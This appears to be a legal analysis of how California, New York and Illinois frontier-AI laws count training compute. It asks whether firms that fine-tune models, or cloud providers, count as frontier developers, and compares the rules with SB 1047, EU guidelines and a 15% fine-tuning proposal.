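**Failed runs** probably don't count, at least if nothing from them survives in the final weights. A frontier model is one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and a discarded run didn't train the model that the company kept. This excludes a lot of compute, since Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that the big AI companies put much of theirs into experiments to find the best training recipe. But if a company restarts a crashed run from weights saved halfway through, the first half still counts because it shaped the final model.

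**Merged models** combine the weights of several models into one, often by averaging. Suppose the bank trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, makes two copies, trains each copy with a further 2.5 × 10^25 on different material, and averages the results. If it counts the shared base once, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Adding both copies' full histories gives 1.7 × 10^26, and counting only the largest single history gives 8.5 × 10^25. Counting the base once seems the most sensible reading of California's act, because it includes every operation that contributed to the merged weights exactly once. Oddly, Erben and colleagues prefer the largest single history when a developer joins existing models as parts of a bigger network, though they concede that a company could hide compute that way.

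**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". A company that trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under the TFAIA and has the duties that apply to internal models, even if it releases only a student below the threshold. It would escape only the duties tied to the student, chiefly the transparency report. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warned that a developer could avoid the TFAIA this way, which overstates the gap. But the student may be the only model the public uses, so Curl's proposal to count the teacher's compute has some merit.

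**Low-precision** operations count in full under California's definition, which covers "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by using less precise arithmetic. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for an experimental design with one-bit weights, but they derived that figure from energy use, and the act counts operations.

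New York's new office could settle some of these questions by rule, but in California the legislature or a court may have to settle them.

### Who has crossed the line

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of published models. According to its paper *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 but only two above 10^26: Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The probable range for Claude Opus 4 was 0.5 to 2 × 10^26, so it may not have crossed 10^26. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25.

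More models surely exceed 10^26 now. Extrapolating from past trends, the same 2025 report projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It counted a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. A current count is hard to find because developers publish so little. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still listed Grok 4, xAI's 2025 successor to Grok-3, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, even though it estimated that frontier training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year. Laboratories may have trained much larger models without disclosing the figures, or they may have shifted compute from single large runs to experiments. They can certainly afford to train models above 10^26. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of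 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, about 70 times the $140 million in the H100 example.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too imprecise to settle a close case. Even the estimates Epoch AI is most confident in may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones by a factor of 30. An attorney general could use such an estimate as a reason to ask questions, but hardly as proof that a company passed 10^26 operations.

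No company outside the technology industry is known to have come close to the threshold. The nearest on the mid-2025 list is the oil company Saudi Aramco, whose Metabrain model took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the threshold. Epoch AI also searched for very large models in biology, audio and game-playing and found none above 10^25 operations, so a drug company with a frontier-scale protein model remains hypothetical. The search covered only publicly disclosed models and would have missed one that a bank, for example, had kept secret. But a training run of this size needs tens of thousands of chips and people who know how to use them, which would be difficult to hide.

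### Counting before training ends

The words "intends to use" bring planned runs under the California and New York laws, so a company first needs to estimate a run's training compute when it plans the run.

Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that it will cross a threshold, because by then it has committed the chips. A bank that has to reserve 32,000 chips would probably know months earlier. Once developers know, European law gives them up to two weeks to notify the Commission. The TFAIA has no such grace period.

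A company can also cross the threshold by changing its plans during training. Suppose the bank budgets for 9 × 10^25 operations, finds after ten weeks that the model is still improving, and decides to train it for 20% longer. It now intends to use 1.08 × 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, it becomes a large frontier developer when it makes that decision and must publish a safety framework on its website the same day. A careful company would treat any plan within about 30% of the threshold as if it were over it.

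A model that crosses the threshold through a series of small updates is easier to miss. If the bank's finished model took 9 × 10^25 operations and each quarterly update adds another 2 × 10^24 to the previous version, the sixth update takes it past the threshold. But if the bank starts each update from the original weights, no version exceeds 9.2 × 10^25. The bank's staff might see no difference between models made in these two ways, so only records of how the bank made each one would show whether it had a frontier model.

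California's act doesn't require a developer to publish its compute total or file it with the state. The company needs the records to know which side of the line it is on, and to show an attorney general who asks. Based on the documentation that Erben and colleagues recommend, and on the disputes above, a company near the threshold should keep:

- the number and type of chips in each phase of training, the hours they ran, the precision of the arithmetic and the measured utilisation;
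- the model's total and active parameters, and the tokens it processed in each phase, including repeats;
- the estimate made before the run, with its date, and every later decision to extend or stop;
- the method and assumptions behind the total, including what the company left out and why;
- the starting weights of every version, and the logs of any discarded or merged runs.

The first item is hard to determine on shared machines. Erben and colleagues note that current tools can't measure each program's utilisation of a chip when several run on it at once. A bank that trains a model and serves it to staff on the same chips may therefore be unable to tell how much of the computing went to training.

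Most companies can skip these calculations and compare their chip-hours with the minimum needed to perform 10^26 operations. At full utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 would need about 14 million hours, which would cost $28 million at $2 an hour. A company that trained its model from scratch on H100s and used fewer hours, counting every experiment and failed run, can prove from its cloud invoices alone that it didn't cross the threshold on those machines.

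## Firms that fine-tune another developer's model

Cloud invoices prove much less when a company starts from someone else's weights, because another company's machines did most of the computation. Suppose the North Carolina bank downloads a model that a laboratory trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and fine-tunes it on a few billion words of its own letters and call transcripts. The fine-tuning takes 5 × 10^22 operations, about one in 6,000 of the finished model's total, and costs about $70,000 at the H100 prices assumed earlier.

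If this makes the bank a frontier developer, it has all the duties of a large one, from the safety framework to the Illinois audit; otherwise it has no duties under any of the three laws. No court appears to have decided the question. The New York and Illinois laws take effect only in January 2027, and California's November 2026 suit is against OpenAI, which trains its own models.

(A company that merely writes instructions for a model, or lets it search the company's documents, can almost certainly ignore the question. It leaves the weights alone and trains nothing.)

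### Whose compute counts

All three laws calculate a model's total compute by adding the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause doesn't specify whether "the developer" must be the company that did the original run.

On one reading, which this report calls the inherited-compute reading, the operations in the original run count toward the total of whoever trains the model next, no matter who did the original run. Fine-tuning is a form of training and the total for the bank's version is above 10^26, so the bank has trained a frontier model. The bank would be a frontier developer even if an employee had only tuned the model for an afternoon on $50 of rented chips. The word "material" would not change this, because even if a court ignored the employee's tuning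 as trivial, the original run alone would exceed the threshold.

On the own-compute reading, the bank's version is still a frontier model, but the bank is not a frontier developer because it did not itself use more than 10^26 operations. The laboratory did, so it remains the only company with duties.

The wording in California and New York favours the own-compute reading. To be a frontier developer in those states, a person must train a frontier model and also meet a condition about the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". That phrase is in both AGORA's copy of the California act and the New York State Senate's text. Here the person is the bank, which has used 5 × 10^22 operations. If lawmakers had wanted to count the laboratory's total as the bank's, they could have left the condition out, since every frontier model has a total above 10^26 by definition. Courts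 are reluctant to read a statute in a way that makes some of its words redundant.

A state attorney general could reply that the words "intends to use" bring planned runs under the law, so the phrase has a purpose even if the bank inherits the laboratory's compute. The computing power must also meet the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original run. The attorney general could therefore argue that a company that builds on the laboratory's weights has "used" the computing that produced them. But this stretches the ordinary meaning of "used", because the bank used the product of that computing, not the computing itself.

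The fine-tuning clause still serves a purpose under the own-compute reading. Laboratories constantly build new versions from their own earlier models. Without the clause, a laboratory that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then added 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning could treat the work as two projects, each below the threshold. The definition of "deploy" also supports the own-compute reading, though more weakly. It includes giving a third party a model for "modification", so the drafters plainly expected outsiders to modify frontier models, yet they wrote no duty specifically for them.

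### What lawmakers wanted

California's stated purposes mostly support the same conclusion. The findings describe a law about the "very most advanced" systems. They also state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The annual review of the definitions is aimed at developers who are themselves at the frontier, a description that would not ordinarily fit a bank that has spent $70,000 adapting a downloaded model.

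The inherited-compute reading would also cover many companies. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reported that in December 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. No known model had passed 10^26 operations at that time. But a popular downloadable model above the threshold could turn thousands of its users into frontier developers, and each would have to post a transparency report before sharing its version.

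The act's safety purpose is an argument against the own-compute reading. The bank's version can presumably do most of what the laboratory's can, and the bank knows far more than the laboratory about how its staff use it. Under the own-compute reading, the bank would have no duty to report a critical safety incident caused by its version, and the laboratory might never hear of it. California's instruction to construe the act liberally helps this argument a little, though a court can't use it to ignore words in a definition.

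A Lawfare article objected to both outcomes. If the original model's compute counts toward each tuner's total, the law could cover Airbnb, which is hardly an AI developer. If it doesn't count, companies such as Cursor (a programming tool), Harvey (legal software) and Character.AI (chatbots with personalities) could tune open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight. As a compromise, the article proposed counting cumulative compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exempt the bank even if it trained a frontier model from scratch, which seems too generous. The article also assumed that California's Department of Technology could make the change itself, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature.

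Law firms' summaries do little to settle whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count that developer's compute as well as its own. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and a summary in the National Law Review is almost identical. Both omit the disputed words. Orrick explains that the total includes later fine-tuning "applied to the model", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) calls the total cumulative, but both statements are true of the model on either reading. The clearest support for counting the original developer's compute comes from the *Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* on the legal website JD Supra, which advises companies to catalogue every foundation model they have "trained,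 fine-tuned, or modified" and to estimate the cumulative compute. However, a lawyer who believed that only the company's own compute counts could still give that advice as a sensible precaution.

### Illinois left the words out

The Illinois definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. It has no equivalent of "the person has used, or intends to use".

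Whether the bank is covered depends largely on what "using" describes. If it describes how the person trains, the person must use more than 10^26 operations, and the bank is not covered. If it describes the model, the phrase only repeats the definition of a frontier model. The first reading has the advantage of giving the phrase a separate meaning. But the specifications again include the original training run, and the wording here ties the computing power to the person less directly.

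The Illinois attorney general could also argue that lawmakers had California's wording available and dropped the words that would have protected the bank. A court might see that as deliberate. But lawmakers may equally have been tidying the text, because the same cut removed the reference to planned runs, which they can hardly have wanted to exclude. An Illinois law that applied to everyone who fine-tunes a model would also be far broader than the California law it is modelled on, and it would be odd for lawmakers to make so large a change by leaving out a phrase.

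Illinois law probably also counts only the compute a firm itself uses, but the case for that reading is much weaker than in California or New York. A mistake would also have the most serious consequences in Illinois, since only its law requires an outside audit. A large company that fine-tunes frontier models and is subject to Illinois law has reason to get legal advice before January 2027.

### Gaps in the own-compute reading

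Under the own-compute reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to another, which trains it with 6 × 10^25 more. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used more than 10^26. New York and Illinois could treat the two companies as a single "person" if they acted in concert. California's act has no such definition, and the New York and Illinois definitions would not apply if the second company had found the weights online.

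Corporate groups raise the same problem. The laws combine affiliates' revenue but have no rule for combining their compute. A carmaker could pre-train a model in one subsidiary and fine-tune it in another, although a court would surely be suspicious.

There is another gap in the rules on transparency reports. A frontier developer must publish one when it deploys "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay from Out of Control, asks who must have made the modifications. The original laboratory often doesn't know that someone has altered its model, and with open weights the modifier may be anonymous. The best answer is that the laboratory need not publish a new report, because the duty falls on a developer that deploys a version, and the laboratory does not deploy the bank's. On the own-compute reading, the bank need not publish one either. If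 the bank puts its tuned model on its website, the public gets only the laboratory's report on the original.

Many companies fine-tune a model by uploading examples to a laboratory's fine-tuning service, and the laboratory adjusts the weights on its own machines. The state laws don't address this arrangement. A bank that orders such a job has arguably "initiated the training" under the inherited-compute reading, but under the own-compute reading the job usually uses far too little compute to matter. The European Commission's guidelines suggest in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor, and by that test the laboratory, not the customer, is modifying the model.

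### SB 1047 used a fixed amount

The clause is hard to interpret partly because California lawmakers had already written a clearer one. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had a separate test for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, became a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that only a company's "own additional compute" counted towards the $10 million.

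At the H100 example's price of $140 million for 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $42 million, so the compute condition was harder to meet than the $10 million cost condition. If performance per dollar rose 30% a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, the same tuning would cost less than $10 million within six years, and the cost condition would then determine who was covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

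SB 1047 also classed a copy of a covered model that someone had tuned more lightly as a "covered model derivative". The tuner had no duties of its own, but the original developer kept some responsibility for the derivative. Before training, the developer had to guard against unsafe modifications and plan tests of whether derivatives might cause critical harm. The TFAIA has no comparable duty.

The definition of a derivative contained a drafting error. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the bank's $70,000 fine-tuning produced neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, although the result might still have counted as a derivative if it was connected to other software. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection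 analysed, had no cost condition for fine-tuning. Lawmakers probably meant to avoid treating companies that spent little on fine-tuning as developers, and then copied the condition into the definition of a derivative, where it made no sense.

### Europe uses one third of the original

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the "provider" of the result, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models). As an "indicative criterion", the Commission expects such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission's FAQ presents this threshold as a firm rule, but the guidelines allow exceptions above and below it.

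The Commission chose a fraction because the same tuning job takes more compute on a bigger model. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations for a model with 10 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 for one with a trillion. A fixed limit would treat the company tuning the larger model as a heavier modifier even though both had used the same data. The Commission argues that the modifier should be responsible because the laboratory that built the original model can't reasonably foresee how so large a change will affect the model's risks. It offers no experiment or calculation to show that the change becomes significant at one third rather than a fifth or a half.

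This rule is much more lenient than the April 2025 draft, which set a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The bank's small tuning job would have exceeded that limit by a factor of about 17. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently qualify under the final version and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

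For an ordinary model, a modifier that qualifies need only document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations, the modified version does too, and the guidelines give the modifier the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission. Any base model near the American threshold falls into that category. The FAQ doesn't mention these additional duties. European rules can also apply to models that never leave the company. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, which could well cover a bank's use.

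Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether several modifications by the same company are counted together. If the bank tunes the 3 × 10^26 model three times, using 4 × 10^25 operations each time and building on the previous version, each round uses 13% of the original compute but the total is 40%. The California and New York laws are clearer on this. The bank has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train the latest version, so it is a frontier developer even on the own-compute reading.

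The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* objects that some modifications change a model's behaviour and risks without using much compute. That criticism applies to every rule here except the inherited-compute reading, which covers any fine-tuning of a model already above the threshold.

### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their proposal for President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws use the same threshold and have the same problem. A developer could stop pre-training just below the threshold, continue training under the name of fine-tuning, and end up with a frontier model that nobody had to report.

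They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They rejected the simpler solution of counting all fine-tuning for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler: most of it uses little compute, and it is too common to track.

The figure comes from a calculation with data from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study in which researchers trained language models of many sizes to find the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The calculation concerns test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The steps are:

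- The loss in the *Chinchilla* data varies by about 1% from chance alone (one standard deviation).
- To be 95% certain that a model has really improved, its loss must therefore fall by about 2%, to 0.98 of its former value.
- Loss falls as compute rises, roughly in proportion to compute^−0.15.
- The compute must therefore grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), which is 1.144, or 14.4% more.

Pistillo and Villalobos then rounded up to 15% to avoid false alarms.

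The arithmetic is correct, but the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning. *Chinchilla* covered models trained from scratch on general text, and a bank that trains a model on mortgage letters may not improve the model's general prediction at all. The 2% is also only the smallest improvement this data could reliably detect, which has no particular connection to danger. With less noisy measurements, the same method would give a lower threshold.

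A bigger problem is that the exponent of 0.15 in the *Chinchilla* formula applies only to the part of the loss above a floor that training cannot remove, and that floor makes up most of the total. With the floor included, a model of *Chinchilla*'s size would need roughly three times the compute, not 14.4% more, to cut its total loss by 2%. However, fine-tuning can greatly improve performance on particular tasks with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show three families of models whose test scores changed after tuning with less than 10% of the original compute, and they cite a method that made drastic improvements with 0.1% to 1%.

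So 15% is best understood as a convention, and a reasonable one, since it is far above what ordinary tuning uses and low enough to catch disguised pre-training. But they misapply it when they suggest that a 15% rule would bring in models that started at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is 15% of the 10^26 threshold, not of the original compute. Such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold. The smallest model that a 15% round of tuning could lift over it starts at about 8.7 × 10^25.

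### Four cases under five rules

The table shows whether a company that tunes another developer's model would become responsible for the result, assuming the company knows the base model's compute and has done no other training. The costs are for the tuning alone, at $140 million per 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos don't specify who is responsible for a model once its fine-tuning counts, so the last column assumes the tuner is.

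| Base model and tuning | Tuning as share of base | Cost of tuning | Inherited compute | Own compute | SB 1047 | European Commission | 15% proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26, tuned with 5 × 10^22 | 0.02% | $70,000 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 3 × 10^26, tuned with 4 × 10^25 | 13% | $56 million | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 × 10^26, tuned with 1.1 × 10^26 | 37% | $154 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
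| 9 × 10^25, tuned with 2 × 10^25 | 22% | $28 million | Yes | No | Probably not | No | Yes |

The $70,000 job is what most companies mean by fine-tuning, and only the inherited-compute reading covers it. The three rules designed with fine-tuning in mind all exempt it. To be covered, the job would need 600 times as much compute under SB 1047, 900 times as much under the 15% proposal and 2,000 times as much under the European guideline. This is some evidence against the inherited-compute reading. If that reading were right, the lawmakers who passed SB 1047 would have reversed their position on fine-tuning a year later without comment, in a bill they were otherwise weakening.

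The $56 million job exceeds SB 1047's fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations but falls below both relative limits, which for this base model are 4.5 × 10^25 (15%) and 10^26 (one third). If the base model had used half as much compute, the same job would have amounted to 27% of it, and the 15% proposal would have covered the job too. The company probably has no obligations under the TFAIA. But a company that can spend $56 million on one tuning job can afford to write a safety framework, so covering the job, as SB 1047 would, seems the most sensible approach here.

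**The $154 million job** is by itself a frontier-scale training run, and calling it fine-tuning makes no difference under any of the rules. The company would have reached the threshold even if it had trained a model from scratch.

**Tuning the smaller model** is the disguised pre-training that worried Pistillo and Villalobos. The base model is below 10^26, and the tuned model, at 1.1 × 10^26, is above it. The inherited-compute reading and the 15% proposal both add the compute from the two stages. SB 1047 probably would not have, because its fine-tuning test applied only to models that were already covered, as Pistillo and Villalobos also concluded. The European guideline doesn't make the tuner a provider, since the tuning used 22% of the base model's compute, which is less than a third. But the original developer remains responsible for its model, which is far above Europe's 10^25 threshold.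 Under the own-compute reading of the American laws, neither company has any duties.

The own-compute reading and the European guideline agree in every row only because of the cases chosen. The two rules have the same limit for the larger base model, since a third of 3 × 10^26 is 10^26. For smaller base models, the European limit is lower. A company that added 5 × 10^25 operations to the 9 × 10^25 model would be a provider in Europe but not a frontier developer in California. For larger base models, the European limit is higher, so the own-compute reading will become the stricter of the two as base models grow. If a laboratory released a model trained with 3 × 10^27 operations, a company could add 5 × 10^26, at a cost of $700 million, and stay within the European guideline while using five times the American threshold.

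Under the 15% proposal, the official total jumps awkwardly at the cutoff. If the bank tunes the 9 × 10^25 model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations, the tuning equals 14.4% of the original compute and doesn't count, so the official total stays at 9 × 10^25 although the actual total is 1.03 × 10^26. If it uses 1.4 × 10^25 operations, the tuning counts in full and the official total rises to 1.04 × 10^26.

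### When the base model's compute is secret

All the rules except the own-compute reading depend on the base model's training compute, which the tuner may be unable to find. None of the state laws requires a laboratory to publish this figure, and few laboratories do. If the weights are public, the bank can count the parameters, but it also needs the number of training tokens to use the formula from the previous section. Outside estimates may be wrong by a factor of three or more, which is too imprecise for a rule based on a fraction. If the best estimate for a base model is 3 × 10^26 but the true figure could be anywhere from 1 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26, then a third of it could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, and the $56 million job might or might not exceed it.

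Only the European guidelines have a fallback. A modifier that can't be expected to know the original compute, and can't estimate it, must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The effect on the table is large:

| Base model and tuning | European limit if the tuner knows the base compute | Fallback limit | Provider under the fallback? |
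|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26, tuned with 5 × 10^22 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 3 × 10^26, tuned with 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26, tuned with 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25, tuned with 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

If a firm doesn't know how much compute was used to train the larger base model, the limit for fine-tuning it is 30 times lower. The $56 million job and the tuning of the smaller model would then both require notifying the Commission, even though the models are the same. For a base model without systemic risk, the fallback limit is a third of 10^23 floating-point operations. Even a $70,000 job would exceed that, but only the lighter duties would apply.

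A strict fallback gives companies a reason to find out the real compute figure, but the laboratory has it, and European law does not obviously help the tuner get it. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider must document computational resources for regulators. The FAQ also lists what a provider must tell companies that build on its model, which includes the model's tasks, architecture and training data, but not its compute. The tuner would have to ask for the figure or make its disclosure a condition of the contract.

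On the inherited-compute reading, an American company would be in a worse position because it would have no fallback. If the bank tuned an open-weight model that it believed took 5 × 10^25 operations, and the true figure was 1.2 × 10^26, it would have been a large frontier developer from the day it began tuning. It would have had no way to know this, and no framework on its website. A transparency report from the laboratory that cites the TFAIA would be a useful warning that the base model is above the threshold. The absence of a report would prove little, because the laboratory might be abroad or might have released the model before the act took effect.

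On the own-compute reading, the bank needs only its own records. This suits California's annual review, which favours definitions that companies can apply in advance. It also lets a company whose total spending on tuning is in the thousands or low millions of dollars disregard the base model's history, at least in California and New York.

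## Cloud providers and data-centre operators

A cloud company has a less predictable role than a company that fine-tunes a model, which decides what the model should learn. The cloud company can supply every chip used to train a frontier model without knowing what its customer is training, or it can run the whole training job for the customer. It may also sell access to other companies' models and train a competing one.

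Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic, resell its Claude models for a fee, own shares in it and sell rival models of their own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Under all three state laws, each duty depends on what a company has done with a particular model, and merely owning computers does not create a duty. A cloud company therefore has to consider each of its roles separately.

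| Role | Trained the model, or initiated its training? | Deploys it? | Operates it? | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out machines | No | No | No | No |
| Running a customer's training | Depends on who makes the decisions | No | Arguable | Possibly |
| Hosting another company's model | No | Yes | Yes | Not because of hosting |
| Training its own model | Yes | Only if third parties can use it | Yes, once it is in use | Yes, above 10^26 operations |

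### Renting out machines

Suppose the Washington State cloud company rents 32,000 H100 chips to the North Carolina bank for 90 days, enough for a run of 10^26 operations. The bank chooses the data, sets up the training software and decides when to stop. In this case the bank, not the cloud company, has trained the model.

The California and New York definitions require that a person has trained a model or initiated its training, which a cloud company doesn't do by renting out its chips. The definitions also refer to computing power that the person "has used". An attorney general who wanted to reach the cloud company could point out that the chips belong to it, but that would address only the second part of the test.

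The test also applies to each model separately. If 200 customers each train a model with 10^24 operations on the same machines, the machines have performed 2 × 10^26 operations in total, but nobody has trained a frontier model. A data-centre landlord, which supplies the building, power and cooling to companies that bring their own chips, is even further from meeting the definition.

Renting doesn't reduce the bank's own duties. It doesn't add a transparency report either, because keeping the finished weights on rented disks is not deployment. The bank would have to make the model available to the cloud company "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". (The cloud company's systems copy files constantly for backup, but that is surely not the copying the drafters had in mind.)

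If an intruder steals the bank's weights from the cloud company's machines and somebody dies as a result, the theft is a critical safety incident. The bank must report it, because the duty covers incidents involving a developer's own frontier models. The cloud company may well discover the intrusion first, but these laws don't require it to tell the state or the bank. The bank's deadline starts only when the bank finds out, so the cloud company's silence could delay the report for weeks. The simplest remedy is a clause in the rental contract requiring the cloud company to notify the bank promptly. The cloud company could also report the theft itself, since all three states must provide a way for members of the public to report incidents.

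### Running a customer's training

Cloud companies also offer to manage training. In the most basic version, they supply software that spreads a job across thousands of chips and restarts it when a chip fails. The bank still makes every decision that shapes the model, so this is little different from renting chips.

In the version where the cloud company does the most, the bank provides a budget and an archive of documents. The cloud company's engineers design the model, add their own data, start the training run, fix it when it goes wrong and deliver the weights. The cloud company has trained a model in any ordinary sense, and its staff have used the computing power. If the training took more than 10^26 operations, the cloud company would be a frontier developer, even though the bank owns the model. The bank has arguably initiated the training, so both could qualify, as with a model commissioned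 from a laboratory.

Most managed services fall between these extremes, and none of the laws provides a test for them. A court would probably ask who designed the model and who could have stopped the training run. The European Commission's guidelines mention control over the weights as a possible factor for fine-tuning services. That factor would point towards the bank if the cloud company deleted its copy on delivery. The two companies can agree on who will prepare the documents, but that agreement doesn't change who trained the model.

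### Hosting another company's model

A cloud company that sells access to Claude deploys a frontier model, because its customers are third parties. It presumably also "operates" the model, because it runs it on its own machines. But only frontier developers have to publish transparency reports, so a cloud company that has never trained a frontier model doesn't have to publish one. The laboratory that trained the model does, because it has also made the model available.

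The position is less clear for a host that has also trained a frontier model, as Google almost certainly has. Under all three laws, "a frontier developer" must publish a transparency report before or when "deploying a new frontier model". The drafters wrote "its frontier models" in the rules on incident reports and misleading statements, but not in this rule. Read literally, this rule would require Google to publish a report on each new Claude model it adds to its cloud service. As a large frontier developer, Google would also have to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, and a state could fine it up to $1 million for a first failure to publish.

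The drafters probably didn't intend this. The summaries concern assessments that a company makes under its own frontier AI framework, which covers only that company's own models. Google would have no assessment of Claude to summarise. The public would also learn very little from a second report on the same model. However, the basic items in the report, such as the release date and intended uses, are unrelated to a framework. A cautious host could cover these items with almost no effort by reproducing the laboratory's system card beside its listing.

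A corporate group might avoid the problem if one subsidiary trains models and another runs the cloud service. The laws add affiliates' revenue together, but they don't treat every affiliate as a frontier developer.

A cloud company that trains its own frontier model is subject to the same rules as any other company that does so. The largest providers easily pass the $500 million revenue test, and they have all the duties the bank would have. They need better records than the bank, because a company that trains on its own chips has no rental invoices to show how much computing it used.

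### The "any person" penalties

It is also unclear whether a host could be fined for lacking the disclosure statement that New York and Illinois require. A host operates models, and the daily penalty for a missing statement applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines.

The broadest reading, that every host needs its own disclosure statement, has serious problems. In its favour, the drafters limited the main penalty clause to "a large frontier developer" but wrote "any person" in the clause on operating without a disclosure, which suggests that they meant something wider. But that clause penalises operating without a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. A host that had never trained a model could not sensibly complete the form, which requires the identity and owners of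 "the large frontier developer". The clause also lets the state collect unpaid assessments, which only large frontier developers have to pay.

A narrower version of the argument is harder to dismiss. The clause doesn't specify whose disclosure must be missing, so an official could argue that a host faces the penalty for running a frontier model only if the laboratory hasn't filed. This would matter most for open-weight models. A New York company might host a frontier model from a foreign laboratory that has never filed in the state, and the company would be much easier to fine than the laboratory. However, the New York State Senate's text sets the penalty for each day "the entity fails to file a disclosure as required", and the Illinois General Assembly's refers in the same way to "the person". Because the law doesn't require hosts to file, a host can't fail to file as required.

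The penalty is therefore best read as applying only to large frontier developers. "Large frontier model" looks like an accidental combination of "large frontier developer" and "frontier model". Another sign of hasty drafting in New York's clause is that the filing duty covers models a developer operates "in whole or in part" in the state, whereas the penalty covers only operation "in part". Read literally, that would seem to exempt a model that ran entirely in New York.

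The sums come to $365,000 for a full year, which is small for a large cloud company but would matter to a small hosting firm. Both states must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, so a host can easily check that a laboratory is listed before offering its model. New York's office could also settle the question by writing rules.

### Training a model together

New York and Illinois treat a group "acting in concert" as one person, so a cloud company and a laboratory could together count as a single frontier developer.

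Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a cloud company's machines. If the cloud company is only a supplier, the start-up is a frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold, so it does not have to write a safety framework and cannot be fined under the main penalty clause. If the two companies are a group, the cloud company's revenue also counts, and the group is a large frontier developer. Neither act specifies which member of the group must publish the framework or pay the fine.

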